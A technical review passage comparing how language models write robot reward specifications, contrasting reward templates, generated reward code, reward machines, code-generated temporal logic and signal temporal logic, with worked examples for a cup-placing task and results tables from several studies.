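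The templates did about as well as the human-written rewards on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on robots with many joints. One published template reward, for a running humanoid, got a normalised score of 0, so it was no better than training directly on the fitness function. Another, for two hands with a kettle and a bucket, had a success rate of 7%.

Only Eureka could revise its rewards after training. That explains just part of its lead, because Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both systems had tried the same number of rewards.

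The switch from planning to reinforcement learning may have made the templates perform worse. The humanoid's reward consisted of three equally weighted penalties, for missing a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and the direction of the target. A humanoid that stands still in the right pose loses 3.6 per step, or 360 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. If the episode ends when it falls, falling after 30 steps reduces the total loss to about 94. Running at the target speed would avoid the loss entirely, but early in training it is easier to reduce the loss by falling. A planner that keeps replanning can't reduce its loss this way because falling doesn't end the episode.

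The kettle reward had a different fault. Two of its terms rewarded moving the kettle's handle and spout towards the bucket's handle. If the kettle's handle and spout are 20 centimetres apart, the two distances add up to 20 centimetres when either one is at the bucket's handle, so these terms don't favour the position needed for pouring.

Ma and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about templates used with MPC. Lu and colleagues used a planner, and in their experiment GPT-5.6 Sol did better with prepared terms than without them.

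A language model can also start from engineers' reward terms without being limited to them. Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the human-written reward as its first program on several of the two-handed tasks, and the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on all of them. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. A template with fixed, equal weights keeps people's choice of variables but prevents the language model from improving how they are combined.

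### The same grid world, two very different results

A comparison across studies seems to favour reward machines strongly. In the MiniGrid task BlockedUnlockPickup, an agent must move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. Wang and colleagues tested generated reward code on this task, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested ARM-FM.

| | Generated reward code | ARM-FM's reward machine |
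|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.6% to 0.7% success | near-perfect reward |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | DQN, which estimates the return of each action |
| Training | 3,000 episodes, plus up to 1,500 while revising the code | 10 million steps |
| Seeds | 10 | 3 |
| Input to the policy | the agent's view of the grid | the observation and the current machine state |

The training budgets alone make the results hard to compare. To total 10 million steps, 3,000 episodes would have to average more than 3,300 steps each, and MiniGrid normally ends episodes on such tasks much earlier. A human-written reward also achieved only 0.8% in Wang and colleagues' setup, so the failure was not specific to the language model's code.

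Long training alone does not explain the result either, because DQN without the machine made no progress in the same number of steps in the ARM-FM experiment. The agent apparently needed reward for subgoals, information about its progress, or both.

The published reward machine gives 0.2 each for the ball, the key and the unlocked door, subtracts 0.3 if the agent loses the key, and gives 1 for the box. Reward code could have given the same rewards by using one variable to track the current stage. Wang and colleagues' programs could store such a variable, but only to compute the reward, and the policy didn't receive it.

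In a separate experiment, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents on up to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once and removed one part of ARM-FM at a time. Agents that received only the machine's rewards learned something, but did worse than agents that also received the sentence for the current machine state. Agents that received only the sentences did poorly. Without the sentences, an agent can't tell which task it is supposed to do, so the sentences would probably help less on a single task.

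The studies' other results are also hard to compare. Both forms work on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, but ARM-FM solved a larger version of KeyCorridor, with help from a person.

### What a fair experiment would hold fixed

A fair experiment would use the same language model for every form, with the same description of the environment, number of revisions and amount of human help. It would train the same learner for the same number of steps and judge the policies by a measure of success that no system had used to choose its rewards.

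The comparison would also have to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of memory. Researchers could train four groups of agents on BlockedUnlockPickup, rewarding them with either ARM-FM's machine or generated code, and either showing the policy the current stage or hiding it. If the code worked once the policy could see the stage, engineers could keep writing code and add the stage as an input. If only the machine's rewards worked, more of the improvement would be due to the form itself.

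The experiment would need to test templates with both reinforcement learning and MPC. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with the humanoid, where the penalties may suit a planner better than a learner whose episodes can end early.

### Having the model write code that writes a formula

An engineer can combine forms, because they can do different jobs in one specification. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses code to write temporal logic. Language models are trained on far more Python than temporal logic, so the system gives the model a small library with one function for each logical operator. The model writes a program that calls these functions, and running the program produces the formula.

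Their planner assumes that a finite run can confirm success, so the cup instruction needs the version in which the ban on touching the vase ends at delivery. In the style of their library, the model might write:

```python
held, shelved, vase = ap("held"), ap("shelved"), ap("vase")
clear = ltl_not(vase)
deliver = ltl_until(clear, shelved)
return ltl_until(clear, ltl_and(held, deliver))
```

This returns ¬*vase* U (*held* ∧ (¬*vase* U *shelved*)). If the model omits an argument, Python reports an error and the system prompts the model for a correction. A program then converts the formula into an automaton and searches the map for the minimum-weight path that satisfies the formula.

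On three sets of instructions, GPT-4o translated 98.9% to 99.9% of sentences correctly this way, compared with 95.2% to 98.7% when it wrote the formulas directly. The difference was larger in mobile robot tests, which included 15 instructions with ordering or repeated visits.

| Model and method | Correct | Valid formula, wrong meaning | Invalid formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formula written directly | 7 | 6 | 2 |
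| GPT-4o, code | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, code without an explanation | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, formula written directly | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Correct syntax accounts for only a small part of GPT-4o's gain, since only two of the eight formulas it got wrong when writing them directly were invalid. Most of the gain came from having the model explain the instruction in a comment before writing the code. Without that explanation, six formulas again had the wrong meaning.

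With the smaller model, code eliminated nine invalid formulas but produced only two more correct ones. This could make the system less safe, because a robot can't act on an invalid formula but will carry out a valid one with the wrong meaning.

The combination's path search is a clearer advantage. On 150 game maps with several objectives each, the system reached the objectives in 79% of tests, while GPT-4o reached them in 8% when it planned the path itself. Some of the remaining failures came from formulas that were too strict. On some maps, every route to an early objective passed through a later one, and the formula forbade visiting the later one first.

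### Learning the symbols and composing the rest

Rabiei and colleagues' robot gets the meaning of its symbols from a map of its surroundings, but the meanings of *held* and *vase* also depend on what the arm does. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learns such meanings by training a neural network as the labelling function, using recorded runs in which every proposition has a label. A reward machine combines the propositions into tasks. The agent can then train on a new task using the network's labels, without anyone writing a new reward.

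The system also learns to estimate how soon the agent can make each proposition true, and how soon it can make it false. For the cup this takes six estimates, two for each proposition. They provide a potential for reward shaping:

Φ(s, u) ≈ max [ V_φ(s) · (r + γ v(u′)) ].

The maximum covers all transitions out of machine state u. V_φ(s) is close to 1 if the agent can soon satisfy the transition's condition φ. The transition's reward is r, and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state. The system takes the smaller of two estimates for "and" and the larger for "or".

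Suppose the gripper is 20 steps from grasping the cup and nowhere near the vase. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for *held* is about 0.82 and the estimate for "not *vase*" is about 1. The smaller estimate gives a potential of 0.81 if v is 1 for Grasped. When the gripper is five steps from grasping the cup, the potential is 0.94. The agent thus receives graded feedback as it approaches the cup, although nobody wrote a distance term.

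The estimates can mislead the agent. In the paper's grid world, an agent between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and to a triangle. Taking the smaller estimate makes it seem close to a red triangle, which may be on the other side of the grid. Such an error can slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

The table gives average returns, measured with the true labels, for the full system and for two versions with less shaping.

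| Task | Full system | Shaping from the machine state alone | No shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, then blue, then green object, never a triangle | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Arm: reveal the green box, then lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm: lift the red box and hold it as long as possible | 1538 | 0 | 0 |

The grid task has the same structure as the cup instruction, and the machine state alone provides nearly enough guidance for it. On the robot arm, random movements almost never lift a box, so an agent without graded feedback within a stage learns nothing.

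The agent also learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no recorded run involved more than one. A comparison network that learned to predict the reward for each whole task did not achieve this. On the robot arm, the policies trained on its predictions earned high reward by the network's estimate but almost none by the true labels.

The labels in these experiments came from simulator code, so in a real kitchen people would need to provide or check them. The researchers also designed the test tasks' reward machines themselves, though they show in an appendix that GPT-4o and o3 can write reward machines from English descriptions.

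### Events that last for a while

A proposition about a single moment can be too easy to satisfy, as when the robot holds the cup near the shelf and then drops it. In April 2026, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, proposed using STL formulas as the conditions for a reward machine's transitions. The machine for the cup could require

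G_[0,2]( 0.05 − d ≥ 0 )

before it moves to Done, meaning that the cup stays within five centimetres of its place for two seconds. If the system measures ten times a second, an ordinary reward machine would need a chain of about 20 states to count to two seconds.

The formula refers to a period that may not be over, so a program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the formula's robustness score. Suppose the largest distance in the first second is three centimetres. The final score can't exceed 0.02, but it could still become negative. If the cup then slips to eight centimetres, the upper bound falls to −0.03, which means the attempt has failed. If the cup stays within three centimetres for the full two seconds, both bounds are 0.02 and the machine can advance.

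Such formulas can also describe when an agent is stuck. For example, a transition could end the episode if a held cup moves less than a centimetre in five seconds, so the arm wouldn't spend training time hovering above the shelf.

Formulas that cover a period of time raise the problem of memory again, because the cup's position and the machine state don't show how long the cup has been in place. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short time windows and let the policy observe the robustness scores. For the two-second rule, a timer would be a more direct input.

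The framework also allows several reward machines to run in parallel and sums their weighted rewards. An engineer who used separate machines for the delivery and the vase would again have to decide how much to penalize a broken vase, which is unnecessary when one machine covers both.

### The cup instruction in a combined form

These systems divide the work in a similar way. Logic or a reward machine handles order and prohibitions, while code, measurements or a trained network determine which propositions are true. Where the learner needs more guidance, a graded reward helps it within each stage. For the cup, a combined specification might look like this:

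| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Order and prohibition | the reward machine with Start, Grasped, Done and Failed, and a reward of 1 for reaching Done |
| *held* | both fingers touch the cup, and it has been at least 5 cm above the table for half a second |
| *shelved* | the cup has rested on the shelf for two seconds with the gripper open |
| *vase* | the robot, or anything it is carrying, touches the vase |
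| Potential in Start | 0.5 × `reach` |
| Potential in Grasped | 0.5 + 0.5 × `carry` |
| Potential in Done and Failed | 0 |

`reach` and `carry` are the distance terms from the reward code. As the gripper's distance to the cup falls from 50 to 10 centimetres, the potential rises from 0.04 to 0.30, so the agent gets early feedback. The agent no longer gains by hovering just above the shelf, because the potential is close to 1 there and each step of waiting subtracts about 0.01 from its reward.

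The division also gives the language model the most freedom where its mistakes do the least damage. A poor formula for `carry` may slow training or make it fail, but the best policy stays the same as long as the potential depends only on the environment state and the machine state. In ordinary reward code, the same mistake could make hovering the best policy.

A mistake in the reward machine changes the goal, but the machine is small enough for a program to check every case. The propositions need the most testing on the real robot, because neither the machine nor the potential can correct a wrong label.

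A correction from the user usually affects only one part. "Don't put it down on the way" changes the machine's transitions, and "the vase's saucer counts too" changes the definition of *vase*. But if the user chooses a different shelf, the engineer has to change both *shelved* and `carry`. If the engineer forgot to update `carry`, it would guide the robot towards the old shelf during training, though the robot would earn its reward only at the new one.
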